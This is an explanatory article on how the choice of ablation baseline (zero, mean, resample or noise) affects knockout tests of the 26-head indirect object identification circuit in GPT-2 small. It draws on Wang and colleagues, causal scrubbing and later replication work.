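# Ablation baselines in the GPT-2 small indirect object identification circuit

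## The task, the circuit and what a knockout does

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and activations to try to recover the algorithm it runs. Most of a large language model may have little bearing on any one narrow behaviour, so they often look for a circuit, a small group of components that performs a single task. They usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, or knockout. They run the model on a task sentence, overwrite the activations of everything outside the circuit, and check whether the model can still do the task. The value that replaces the old activations is called the ablation baseline, and the researcher has to choose it.

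Most of the argument about baselines has been about a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the field and uses it to check that six discovery algorithms find the right heads.

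### The task

An IOI sentence introduces two people and then has one of them give something to the other:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right continuation is "Mary". IO labels the position of the indirect object's name (Mary), S1 and S2 label the first and second mentions of the subject (John), and END labels the last token, here "to", where the model makes its prediction. A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads as one unit. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a short list of common words. Every filler is one token long, so sentences from the same template line up position by position. Either IO or S1 can come first.

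The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The study's main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the subject's name. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favour of the IO name, and it ranks the IO name above the subject's 99.3 percent of the time. However, its average probability for the IO token is only 49 percent. Because the logit difference ignores all other tokens, a damaged model that gave names in general a lower probability could still score well, as long as it favoured the IO name over the subject's.

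### GPT-2 small

The model has 12 layers. Each has 12 attention heads (144 in total), followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. At every position the model carries a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Each component reads from this sum and adds its output to it. The heads in a layer do this independently and in parallel.

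Heads are the components that move information from one position to another. At a given position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones to get attention weights. It then uses these weights to combine the value vectors from the same positions, and writes the result into the residual stream at the query's position. "Head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

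The additive structure makes knockouts easy to perform. Each head adds one term to the sum, so an experimenter can replace that term with another vector without changing the other terms already there. Later heads, however, compute their queries, keys and values from the altered sum, so the replacement vector becomes part of their input.

### The circuit

A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discarding the name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the 26 heads implement this procedure, and they sort the heads into seven classes.

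| Class | Heads | Active at | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | copy information about the subject's name one position forward |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | attend back to S1 and record that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | record the same thing by way of the token after S1 |
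| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | attend to S2 and steer the Name Movers away from the subject |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | take over the copying when the Name Movers are knocked out |

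The central link runs from the S-Inhibition heads to the queries of the Name Mover heads. It carries the identity of the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, and the position where that name first appeared, which they call the position signal. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) supports this routing with a different method. It ranked the inputs to the Name Mover heads over 100 IOI sentences, and the S-Inhibition heads came first among the inputs to the queries but tenth among the inputs to the keys.

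The table leaves out MLPs because Wang and colleagues kept them running as usual in every experiment on the circuit, along with the layer norms (rescaling steps between components) and the embeddings. The task also depends on the MLPs, since knocking out all of them after the first layer lowers the logit difference from about 3.56 to −1.1. The claim about 26 heads is therefore about which heads the task needs when the MLPs are working.

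### From a list of heads to a model that runs

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a computational graph M and define a circuit C as a subgraph of M responsible for some behaviour. Each node is a component, in this case an attention head, and each edge carries one component's output to a particular later component. A head that writes its output at two token positions, or places in the sentence, counts as two separate nodes. An S-Inhibition head, for example, belongs to the circuit only at the END position. Counted this way, the circuit contains 1.1 percent of all head-position pairs.

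A subgraph cannot produce a prediction by itself, because its heads expect to read a full residual stream. Wang and colleagues get around this by defining the circuit's output, C(x), as the output of the whole model on input x when everything in M that is not in C has been knocked out. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the same idea as an intervention:

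C(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every activation a outside C

Here a is the activation the model would have computed, and ã is its replacement. The formula doesn't specify ã, which could be a vector of zeros, an average over many sentences, or the activation from another sentence. The same list of heads computes a different function under each choice. Wang and colleagues used an average over sentences with three different names.

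An experiment in their appendix shows how much the result can depend on ã. They ran the model on ordinary IOI sentences and replaced only the output of the four S-Inhibition heads, using the output those heads produce on an altered version of the sentence. When the altered sentence had random names in the same arrangement, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept the original names but swapped the first two, the difference fell to −0.99. When it exchanged the roles of the two people, so that the token signal and the position signal were both wrong, the difference fell to −3.16, and the model preferred the subject about as strongly as it had preferred the indirect object before.

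With the same heads and test sentences, knocking out the S-Inhibition heads produces a drop of 1.1, 4.5 or 6.7, depending on the replacement. All three are valid measures of how much the heads matter, but the first replacement scrambles only the identity of the name, while the other two send the Name Movers misleading signals. The same issue arises on a larger scale when the 118 heads outside the circuit are knocked out, because the circuit's heads still have to work with whatever those 118 now contribute.

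### How well the circuit does

Wang and colleagues evaluate a finished circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same criteria to a circuit for an unrelated task. All three criteria use F(C), the average logit difference over IOI sentences when circuit C runs with the rest of the model knocked out. F(M) is the same average for the intact model.

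**Faithfulness** asks that the circuit perform like the model, which means that the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The model scores 3.56 and the circuit falls short by 0.46, or 13 percent, so it recovers 87 percent of the model's logit difference. This is the headline result of the study. Miller and colleagues work with the percentage itself, under the name logit difference recovered:

logit difference recovered = 100 × F(C) / F(M)

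The circuit should score 100 percent of what the full model scores, and a higher score is also an error. Removing both Negative Name Movers from the circuit raises its score from about 3.10 to 4.07, or 114 percent of the model's. The reduced circuit is a worse description of GPT-2 small because it separates the two names better than the model does.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits side by side, either of which is enough to solve the task. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. **Completeness** is meant to catch this. For every subset K of the circuit's nodes, knocking out K should hurt the circuit and the full model alike, so that the incompleteness score

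|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

stays small (C ∖ K is the circuit without the nodes in K). In the example, let K be the sub-circuit the researcher found. The circuit is now empty and fails, while the full model carries on with the other copy.

The circuit fails the study's strictest test of completeness. Its 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A greedy search, which built K one node at a time to maximize the score, found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, compared with a full-model logit difference of 3.56. These subsets mixed heads from different classes. One contained two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head, and Wang and colleagues do not explain what these heads have in common.

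Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no Backup or Negative Name Movers and only two Induction and two Duplicate Token heads. Its gap to the full model is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so judging by faithfulness alone, one would keep the naive circuit and discard the other 13 heads. The case for the larger circuit rests on completeness. When random subsets or whole classes of heads are removed, the full model does much better than the naive circuit, which shows that the naive circuit is missing something. But the larger circuit loses this advantage under the greedy search, where the two circuits do about equally badly.

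**Minimality** guards against padding. For every node v in the circuit there should be some set K of other nodes such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a real difference:

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| should be large

The set K accounts for redundancy, since removing one of two heads that do the same job may change little unless the other is already knocked out. With Previous Token head 2.2 already knocked out, the circuit scores 2.28. Knocking out 4.11 as well lowers the score to 1.31, a drop of more than a quarter of the model's logit difference. The Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 have much smaller effects. Even with K chosen to maximize its effect, each lowers the score only from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1 percent of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues count this as a nontrivial effect, but it is weak evidence that a head is part of the mechanism, especially since the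 size of the effect depends on what the experimenter put in place of all the other heads.

That dependence also occurs outside GPT-2 small. In one of the tests in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a circuit of 189 heads had a margin for the right answer of 1.26 when the remaining heads took their activations from other inputs, and 1.62 when they took a mean. The intact model's margin was 1.14.

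### Finding heads and testing them

Wang and colleagues intervened on activations for two different purposes, with two different procedures. To *find* heads they used path patching, which measures how much one head affects a chosen receiver directly, without going through other heads. The receiver might be the queries of the Name Movers, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. The procedure takes an IOI sentence and a copy of it with three random names, and runs as follows:

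1. Run the model on both sentences and store all the activations.
2. Run it again on the IOI sentence, giving the head under study its output from the three-name copy and holding every other head at its stored IOI output. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver computes under these conditions.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more with the recorded value in the receiver, let everything after it respond, and read off the change in logit difference.

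A large average change over more than 200 such pairs indicates that the head is an important direct input to that receiver. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits in this way to find most of the classes in the table and the connections between them.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests the finished circuit with knockouts, which are less selective than path patching. A knockout changes a head's output for every later component that reads it, and the faithfulness test knocks out everything outside the circuit at once. The 87 percent is therefore a score for a set of heads at certain positions and doesn't test the connections that path patching traced between them. Path patching also took each replacement activation from a single three-name sentence, while the knockouts used an average over several.

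## What zero, mean and resample ablation each remove

Researchers have mainly used four kinds of replacement value when ablating a head. In the table, a(x) is a component's activation on the test sentence x at one token position, and ã is its replacement. D is the reference distribution, the collection of sentences that supplies the averages and samples.

| Baseline | Replacement value |
|---|---|
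| Zero | ã = 0 |
| Mean | ã = E[a(x′)], the average over sentences x′ from D |
| Resample | ã = a(x′), for one sentence x′ drawn at random from D |
| Gaussian noise | ã = a(x + ε), where ε is random noise on the embeddings of chosen tokens |

The task sentences for the IOI circuit form the IOI distribution. D is usually the ABC distribution, which consists of versions of these sentences with three different names.

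Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the formulas for zero, mean and resample ablation. They also define total ablation, in which the replacement is statistically independent of the input x and so carries no information about the test sentence to later components. Gaussian noise does not meet this definition, because the original embedding remains under the noise and the other tokens in the sentence keep their embeddings. How much information survives depends on the size of the noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it at three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a model can still find the right completion with slightly less noise than earlier work on factual recall had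 used.

Noise can also break parts of the model that the experimenter wanted to leave alone. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the S2 token in IOI sentences, then restored one head at a time to its normal output and measured how much of the model's performance returned. When they corrupted S2 with noise, restoring Duplicate Token head 0.10 seemed to make the model worse, although this head normally helps with the task. This did not happen when they replaced S2 with the other person's name. Noise largely removed the head's usual attention from S2 back to S1, which may explain the anomaly. The attention was probably lost because a head in the first layer reads the noisy embeddings directly. Zhang and Nanda treat this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into internal states that it does not reach on ordinary text. By 2024, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers were not using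 noise much, and the argument over the IOI circuit has been about zero, mean and resample ablation.

### The case against zero

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream, as if someone had deleted it from the model. Wang and colleagues reject this baseline because they consider zero an arbitrary value. Nothing in training makes a head output zeros when it has no relevant information to add. A head might write a large vector on every sentence and vary only slightly around it, in which case that vector is its neutral state and zero is far from it.

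They add that later components might rely on a head's average activation as an implicit bias term. To see how, split the activation into its average μ and a deviation δ(x) that depends on the sentence, and consider a neuron in a later MLP that applies a function g to what it reads from the head, plus its own learned bias c:

g(w · a(x) + c) = g(w · δ(x) + [w · μ + c])

The term w · μ is the same for every sentence, so the neuron's effective bias is the quantity in square brackets. Suppose w · μ is 3 and c is −2. The effective bias is then 1, and the neuron is normally on. Mean ablation removes w · δ(x) and leaves the effective bias at 1. Zero ablation lowers it to −2, so the neuron needs an input of more than 2 from elsewhere to switch on. A similar shift can occur in every later neuron or head that reads from the missing component, and the faithfulness test knocks out 118 heads completely.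 A circuit that fails under zero ablation might be missing heads that carry information about the names, or it might have all the heads it needs but be running in a model whose later layers have lost their usual effective biases.

The last premise is Wang and colleagues' finding that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. They give no numbers, and they say only that the noise is "perhaps" connected to the missing bias. The finding adds little to the argument, but the point about biases does not depend on it.

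Dropout gives some reason to prefer zero ablation. This training method sets random activations to zero so that the network learns to work without them, and Wang and colleagues suspect it is why GPT-2 small has Backup Name Mover heads. The model has therefore at least been trained with some activations set to zero. However, ordinary dropout removes scattered entries, which is a much milder disturbance than removing the entire output of more than a hundred heads at once.

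### What varies and what stays constant

Wang and colleagues use means instead of zeros because a mean removes the information that varies across the reference distribution and preserves what is constant. If a head outputs a different name on each sentence, averaging removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that the head is outputting a name. Miller and colleagues apply the same principle to resampling, since a sample from the reference distribution also contains whatever all its sentences have in common.

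With the IOI circuit, the test sentences come from one distribution and the replacement values from another, so it helps to split the activation into three parts:

a(x) = μ_ABC + (μ_IOI − μ_ABC) + δ(x)

μ_ABC and μ_IOI are the head's averages over the two distributions. The term in brackets is information that all IOI sentences share and ABC sentences lack on average, and δ(x) is whatever changes from one IOI sentence to the next. Ablating with the ABC mean keeps μ_ABC and removes the other two terms.

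As an example, an invented head has an output with three coordinates. The first records that a name comes next, and equals 2 in both IOI and ABC sentences. The second records that a name is repeated, and equals 1 in IOI sentences and 0 in ABC sentences. The third records which name it is. There are only two possible names, +1 and −1, and they are equally common.

| Value in the head's place | A name is due | A name is repeated | Which name |
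|---|---|---|---|
| Original output on an IOI sentence | 2 | 1 | +1 or −1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IOI mean | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ABC mean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ABC resample | 2 | 0 | +1 or −1, unrelated to the test sentence |

Zero ablation removes all three pieces of information, including that the next word should be a name, which doesn't help tell Mary from John. Under zero ablation, a circuit can therefore need extra heads just to establish that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues note that some researchers might want those heads in the circuit, in which case zero ablation would be the right choice. Wang and colleagues wanted to study how the model picks between two names, so they needed an ablation that kept the information that a name comes next.

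The IOI mean removes only the identity of the name. It leaves the signal that a name is repeated, which a model can use to solve the task, so Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC sentences instead. The ABC mean and the ABC resample differ only on the third coordinate. The mean is 0 there, which the head never produces, while the resample is the head's actual value on some other sentence.

Noise has no row in the table because its effect depends on how the head responds to a damaged embedding. Adding the noise directly to the head's output would give (2, 1, ±1) plus a random error in each coordinate, and the three signals would be readable only if the errors were small.

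### The case for resampling

In their November 2022 preprint, Wang and colleagues argue against zero ablation but give no argument against resampling, which they use themselves in path patching. Of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compare, only the IOI study uses a mean. The other six take their activations from individual runs.

The fullest argument for resampling comes from Redwood Research, where most of the IOI study's authors worked. In *Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) describe a method for testing an explanation of a model by swapping every activation that, according to the explanation, can be swapped without harm. They first ask what researchers mean when they say a component doesn't matter for some behaviour. If this meant that the rest of the model never uses the component's output, one could test the claim by replacing that output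 with enormous numbers or the error value NaN ("not a number"). That would break nearly any real model, so it can't be what researchers mean.

Chan and colleagues propose the weaker claim that the behaviour may depend on the component's activations having their usual size and spread, but does not depend on which input produced them. The most direct test is to replace the activation with one from another randomly chosen input. The replacement has the properties that the component's activations normally have, but no connection to the right answer.

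*Causal Scrubbing* argues in an appendix that zero and mean ablation fail as tests of this claim, and gives three reasons. One is that both take the model off distribution. The mean of a set of activations need not resemble any of them. For example, if a component's activations were spread evenly around a circle, their mean would be the centre, where there are no activations. Later layers haven't been trained on such a value, so the model might perform worse or better than it should.

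Mean ablation can also affect measured performance unpredictably. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a quantity and gives higher estimates whenever one of its modules is at its mean, a state that never occurred in training. Although the module is irrelevant to the data at hand, mean ablation makes it look useful on examples where the model tends to guess too high, because the errors grow, and harmful on examples where the model tends to guess too low, because the errors shrink.

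Their remaining reason is that the model may depend on the variation in a module's output. Suppose a model has three modules and normally uses M1 and M2. Because it was trained with dropout, M3 takes over when M2 outputs zero, and the model performs almost as well. If M2's average output is zero, replacing its output with zeros or with its mean makes M3 take over. Performance barely changes, and the researcher concludes that M2 was doing nothing. A resampled output would keep M3 inactive while supplying the wrong information, so performance would fall.

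Chan and colleagues admit that this example is somewhat unrealistic, but GPT-2 small does something similar. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because the Backup Name Movers compensated. A researcher who judged by this knockout alone would have concluded that the three heads hardly matter. Resampling might have given a different result, because a Name Mover that copies a wrong name may not trigger its backups as an averaged one does. Wang and colleagues do not report trying it.

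The argument that resample ablation keeps activations in distribution is weaker when testing a whole circuit. Each resampled activation is one the head really produces, but the combination is new. If the test sentence is about Mary and John and the sample is about Alice, Bob and Carol, the residual stream contains signals about Mary and John from heads in the circuit and signals about Alice, Bob and Carol from heads outside it. No ordinary sentence produces that combination either.

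The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* discusses whether to take all the unimportant activations from one other input or draw them from several. Chan and colleagues consider these options reasonable and say they test slightly different hypotheses. They don't draw every activation separately, because they want the inputs to keep some of their usual correlations, though they are not sure which correlations matter. Heimersheim and Nanda say that activations from another prompt tend to take a model less far off distribution than zeros or means do, which seems about right.

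### The wrong answer inside a resample

A resample carries information from the input that produced it. In the invented head, the ABC resample has a definite name in its third coordinate, and later components will use that name just as they would use the right one. Li and Janson describe the danger as "spoofing" the model into taking one input for another. The experiment on the S-Inhibition heads in the previous section is an extreme case. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with the two people's roles exchanged, the model scored the subject's name above the indirect object's.

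Miller and colleagues found a stark example in a different circuit, which Nanda and colleagues had described in the open language model Pythia-2.8B. This circuit is involved in recalling which sport a famous athlete plays. A typical prompt contains a statement that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by a question about the sport of Phil Simms, a football player. The matching corrupted prompt has Babe Ruth, a baseball player, in place of Simms. The possible answers are football, baseball and basketball, and the score is the percentage of prompts on which the correct sport gets the highest logit.

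Mean-ablating the whole model gives an accuracy of roughly 33 percent, the same as guessing randomly among three sports. Resampling the whole model gives 0 percent, and so does resampling everything outside the circuit. In each pair, the corrupted prompt is about an athlete from a different sport, so the resampled activations always favor a wrong answer, and the circuit has to overcome that signal to score above zero. Miller and colleagues do not think this result refutes the circuit, because Nanda and colleagues were looking for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found everything needed to output it.

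Accuracy under full resampling is 0 percent partly because the experimenters always paired athletes from different sports. If they had drawn the second athlete at random, with the three sports equally common, about a third of the pairs would have shared a sport. A fully resampled model that normally gives the correct sport for each athlete would then have been right about a third of the time, the same as under mean ablation.

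IOI experiments with ABC sentences have no such rule. The three names in the sample are chosen independently of the two in the test sentence and will usually include neither. Activations from a sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol may well raise the logits of those names, but the logit difference compares only Mary with John. A resample can still disturb that comparison, for example by drawing a Name Mover's attention to the wrong position, but it doesn't systematically favour the subject the way the Babe Ruth prompt favours baseball. The sports result therefore gives little reason to expect the same collapse in the IOI circuit. That result matters more for measures such as the probability of the IO token, which falls when any other name's logit rises.

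### When a mean and a resample give the same score

How much the choice between an ABC mean and an ABC resample can affect the average logit difference depends on the route from the ablated head to the output. Take a head whose output goes straight to the logits and leave out the final layer norm for the moment. The logit difference is then a sum,

LD(x, ã) = R(x) + u(x) · ã

where u(x) is the direction that raises the IO name's logit relative to the subject's, and R(x) is the contribution of everything else. Under mean ablation this becomes

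R(x) + u(x) · E[a(x′)]

Under resampling, the average over all possible choices of x′ is

E[R(x) + u(x) · a(x′)] = R(x) + u(x) · E[a(x′)]

On a purely additive path, mean and resample ablation give the same average logit difference, because the wrong names in the samples raise it as much as they lower it, and these effects cancel when averaged. The logit difference recovered is also the same, since it is this average divided by the full model's score.

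The result requires that R(x) not change with the replacement, that the choice of x′ not depend on the names in x, and that the mean be exact. The second condition rules out pairs like those in the sports experiment. The third matters because an average over n independent sentences varies between draws, with 1/n of the variance of a single activation. A resample is the case n = 1.

The equality holds on average but need not hold for individual sentences. Suppose the third coordinate of the invented head adds directly to the logit difference, and everything else contributes 0.5. Under mean ablation, the logit difference is 0.5 on every sentence. Under resample ablation, it is 1.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. The average is still 0.5, but the wrong name has the higher logit on half of the sentences, so accuracy is 50 percent under resample ablation and 100 percent under mean ablation.

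If exact ABC mean ablation and ABC resample ablation give different average logit differences, the gap must come from a nonlinear part of the model. In GPT-2 small, the nonlinear parts are attention, the MLPs and layer norm, all of which process the ablated heads' new outputs.

Attention weights come from a softmax, which turns scores into proportions and levels off near 0 and 1. Suppose a Name Mover attends to only two positions and its score for the IO name is higher by 2. It then puts 88 percent of its attention on that name. If resampled heads raise or lower the gap by 2 with equal probability, the attention becomes either 98 or 50 percent, an average of 74. Raising the gap adds only 10 percentage points, while lowering it removes 38, so when the circuit is already mostly right, random disturbances lower its attention to the right name on average.

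MLP neurons in GPT-2 apply a curved function called GeLU, which is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. A neuron whose only input is the third coordinate of the invented head outputs 0 under mean ablation. Under resample ablation it outputs 0.84 or −0.16, which average 0.34. Whether this change in output raises or lowers the logit difference depends on how the rest of the model uses it.

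Layer norm rescales the residual stream according to its overall size, and averaging makes vectors shorter. The invented head's ABC mean, (2, 0, 0), has length 2, while each resample, (2, 0, ±1), has length 2.24. Suppose a circuit head adds a signal of 1 in a fourth coordinate. Dividing by the combined vector's length leaves a signal of 0.45 with the mean and 0.41 with a resample, so the circuit head has about 10 percent more influence under the mean. This example ignores that real layer norm first subtracts the average coordinate. The effect could grow when many heads are ablated together, since each resampled head adds variation that the mean removes.

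The attention and layer norm examples both favour the mean, and so do the measured scores. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit was less faithful under resample ablation than under mean ablation. Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI study, later applied causal scrubbing to the circuit and recovered 50 percent of the logit difference, compared with the original 87 percent. He attributed this partly to resampling being "more destructive than mean ablation in this case" and partly to a stricter test that selects paths instead of heads.

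Neither result shows which part of the model causes the gap in the average. An experimenter could find out by fixing the attention weights, layer norm scales and MLP outputs at their values from the mean-ablated run while resampling the heads. The gap should then disappear, and releasing the three one at a time would show which of them contribute to it.

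## Why the average is taken over sentences with three different names

Wang and colleagues generate ABC sentences from the same 15 templates as IOI sentences. One of the templates is

"After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]"

where [B] is the subject and [A] is the indirect object, whose last mention the model has to predict. Each template also has a version with the first two names exchanged. The usual labels for the two versions give the order of the names with the answer included, so the one above is BABA, and ABBA is the one where the indirect object comes first. An IOI sentence needs two random names. An ABC sentence has three unrelated names, one for each slot before the answer. A matched pair looks like this:

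- IOI: "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- ABC: "After Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"

Both sentences have 14 tokens, and Carol is in the same position as the second John. Averaging depends on this alignment because a head's mean activation at the tenth token is only useful if that token has the same role in every sentence. A two-token name would shift every later token one place to the right. The ABC sentence has the same grammar as the sentence with two Johns but no single right answer, since Carol could be giving the drink to Alice or to Bob.

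The code repository *Edge Attribution Patching* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) contains a later copy of the dataset code. Conmy also worked on the IOI study. The program takes an IOI sentence, keeps its place and object, and puts in three new names. It draws each name independently from a list of 109, leaving out only the two original names, so two of the three new names are the same in about 3 percent of sentences, too few to shift an average much. The file also uses the label "ABC" for a different set of templates, in which [A], [B] and [C] go somewhere together and [B] and [C] give something to [A]. Using these by mistake would be a more serious problem, because they repeat two names and an average over them would contain the kind of signal that Wang and colleagues wanted to remove.

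### What each average keeps

Wang and colleagues decided against averaging over IOI sentences because that mean "would not remove enough information helpful for the task", such as the fact that a name repeats. The mean over ABC sentences, which have three different names, lacks this information but still contains the grammar, including the fact that the next word is the name of whoever receives the drink.

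Wang and colleagues compute a separate mean for each template to preserve the grammar, because the same position can have a different role in different templates. In the "After" template above, the tenth token is the second mention of the subject. In "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", it is the full stop after "store". In "The store Mary and John went to had a drink. John gave it to", it is "drink". An average over all three would blend a name, a punctuation mark and a noun, and later layers would receive a value that fits none of them.

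The table compares four constant replacement values. The IOI and ABC means are taken within a template, and the last column gives an average over ordinary web text.

| Information | Zero | IOI mean | ABC mean | Web text mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the head outputs on average on any text | removed | kept | kept | kept |
| Grammatical role of the position | removed | kept | kept | removed |
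| A name is due | removed | kept | kept | removed |
| A name is repeated | removed | kept | removed | removed |
| Where the repeated name first stood | removed | depends on how the two name orders are averaged | removed | removed |
| Which names occur | removed | removed | removed | removed |

The web text mean and zero differ only in the top row. In an online discussion of their results, Miller and colleagues agreed with a commenter that a mean over web text should work as well as zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name. The commenter added that "mean ablation" is underspecified until the experimenter names a distribution. The web text mean may even be better for this purpose, because it preserves the head's average contribution to later layers. The main objection to zero ablation was that it removes this contribution.

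The ABC mean may reverse the repetition signal instead of removing it. A head might write one value when a name repeats and the opposite value when a name is new. Its ABC mean would then be the value for a new name, and the circuit would have to work against a signal that no name repeats. This has to be checked for each head separately, and there is some evidence on whether it happens in the S-Inhibition heads.

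The ABC mean also averages over the places and objects that fill a template. A resample from the matched ABC sentence keeps them, because the program changes only the names. If a head outside the circuit carries information about the word "store", mean ablation removes it but matched resampling doesn't. Removing it should have little effect on the logit difference, which compares only the two people's names.

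### The value of the position signal

To choose Mary over John, the model needs more than the fact that some name repeats. The position where the repeated name first appeared is nearly enough, because a Name Mover that avoids that position is left with the other name. How much harm averaging over IOI sentences would do therefore depends largely on whether the mean keeps this position signal and how much the model relies on it.

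Wang and colleagues measured this by giving the four S-Inhibition heads their outputs from altered sentences, which they built from three changes. One replaces both people's names with random names, keeping the pattern of repetition. Another exchanges the first two names. The last turns the second mention of the subject into the indirect object's name. Alone and in combination, these changes give every pairing of an original or inverted position signal with an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. For a test sentence with the names Mary, John, John, the results are:

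| Names in the altered sentence | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

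Wang and colleagues summarise the six values with a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is inverted. T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for an inverted one. The position of the repeated name affects the logit difference more than twice as much as its identity does. To a good approximation, the two effects add, and Wang and colleagues put the average error at 7 percent of the normal logit difference.

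All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula reduces the average error to about 0.10. With this constant, the model should score 0.28 when the S-Inhibition heads carry neither signal (P and T are both 0), but none of the six datasets covers that case.

The study's minimality tests include a similar case. With everything outside the circuit already ablated, Wang and colleagues knocked out all four S-Inhibition heads using ABC means, and the logit difference fell to 0.24. The close match with 0.28 is partly coincidence, since this test started from the circuit's score of about 3.10 rather than the full model's. Still, the result suggests that the ABC mean leaves these heads roughly neutral between the two names and doesn't introduce a strong misleading signal.

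### ABBA and BABA

The repeated name first appears in second place in ABBA sentences and in first place in BABA sentences. Averaging over equal numbers of both orders of a template should therefore roughly cancel the position signals in the IOI mean. Averaging each order separately preserves the position signal in full, because it is the same in every sentence of the group.

Suppose an experimenter ablates the S-Inhibition heads with a mean taken over IOI sentences in only one name order. That mean carries the correct position signal but no particular name, which is roughly the situation in the "Alice, Bob, Bob" row of the table. The model's logit difference should then be about 2.45, or 69 percent of normal, even though the experimenter has nominally knocked out all four heads. With the pooled mean, the formula and its added constant predict a logit difference of about 0.28.

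Wang and colleagues write that they average "across samples of the same template", which could mean averaging the two orders together or separately. The dataset code in *Edge Attribution Patching* suggests separate averages. For a mixture of both orders, the code takes the first seven templates in each order, numbers the 14 resulting versions separately, and groups the sentences by number. This is an inference, because the averaging happens in other code, but any average within these groups would keep the orders separate.

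The replication by Miller and colleagues separates templates and name orders. *Experiment utils*, a documentation page for their code library, describes a function that runs one template in one name order at a time. By default, the function replaces activations with their mean over the corrupted sentences, computed separately for each token position.

When the mean is computed separately for each group, there is a stronger reason not to use IOI sentences than the one Wang and colleagues give. A mean over IOI sentences would preserve both the fact that a name repeats and that name's first position, which is nearly enough to identify the answer.

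ABC sentences avoid the problem. When all three names are different, the ABBA and BABA versions of a template produce the same kind of sentence, for example one in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Carol gives the drink. The two groups have the same mean apart from sampling error, so pooling them doesn't change the expected replacement value.

This also helps explain why Miller and colleagues found that the circuit recovers more of the logit difference on BABA sentences than on ABBA sentences. Since the expected ABC means are identical, the gap probably comes from how the model and the circuit process the test sentences. These sentences differ, for example, in the token after S1, where the Previous Token heads act. In the "After" template, this token is "and" in the BABA version and "went" in the ABBA version.

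### References that isolate one signal

Replacing a head's output with its average over ABC sentences removes information about the repetition of a name, its position and its identity all at once. If ablating a head this way lowers the score, that alone doesn't show which of these the head was carrying. The datasets with altered signals can separate them.

Wang and colleagues used the datasets to find the source of the position signal. They replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as the same replacement in the S-Inhibition heads. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the change was less than 8 percent of the corresponding fall. These heads therefore contribute mainly the position of the repeated name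 rather than the name itself.

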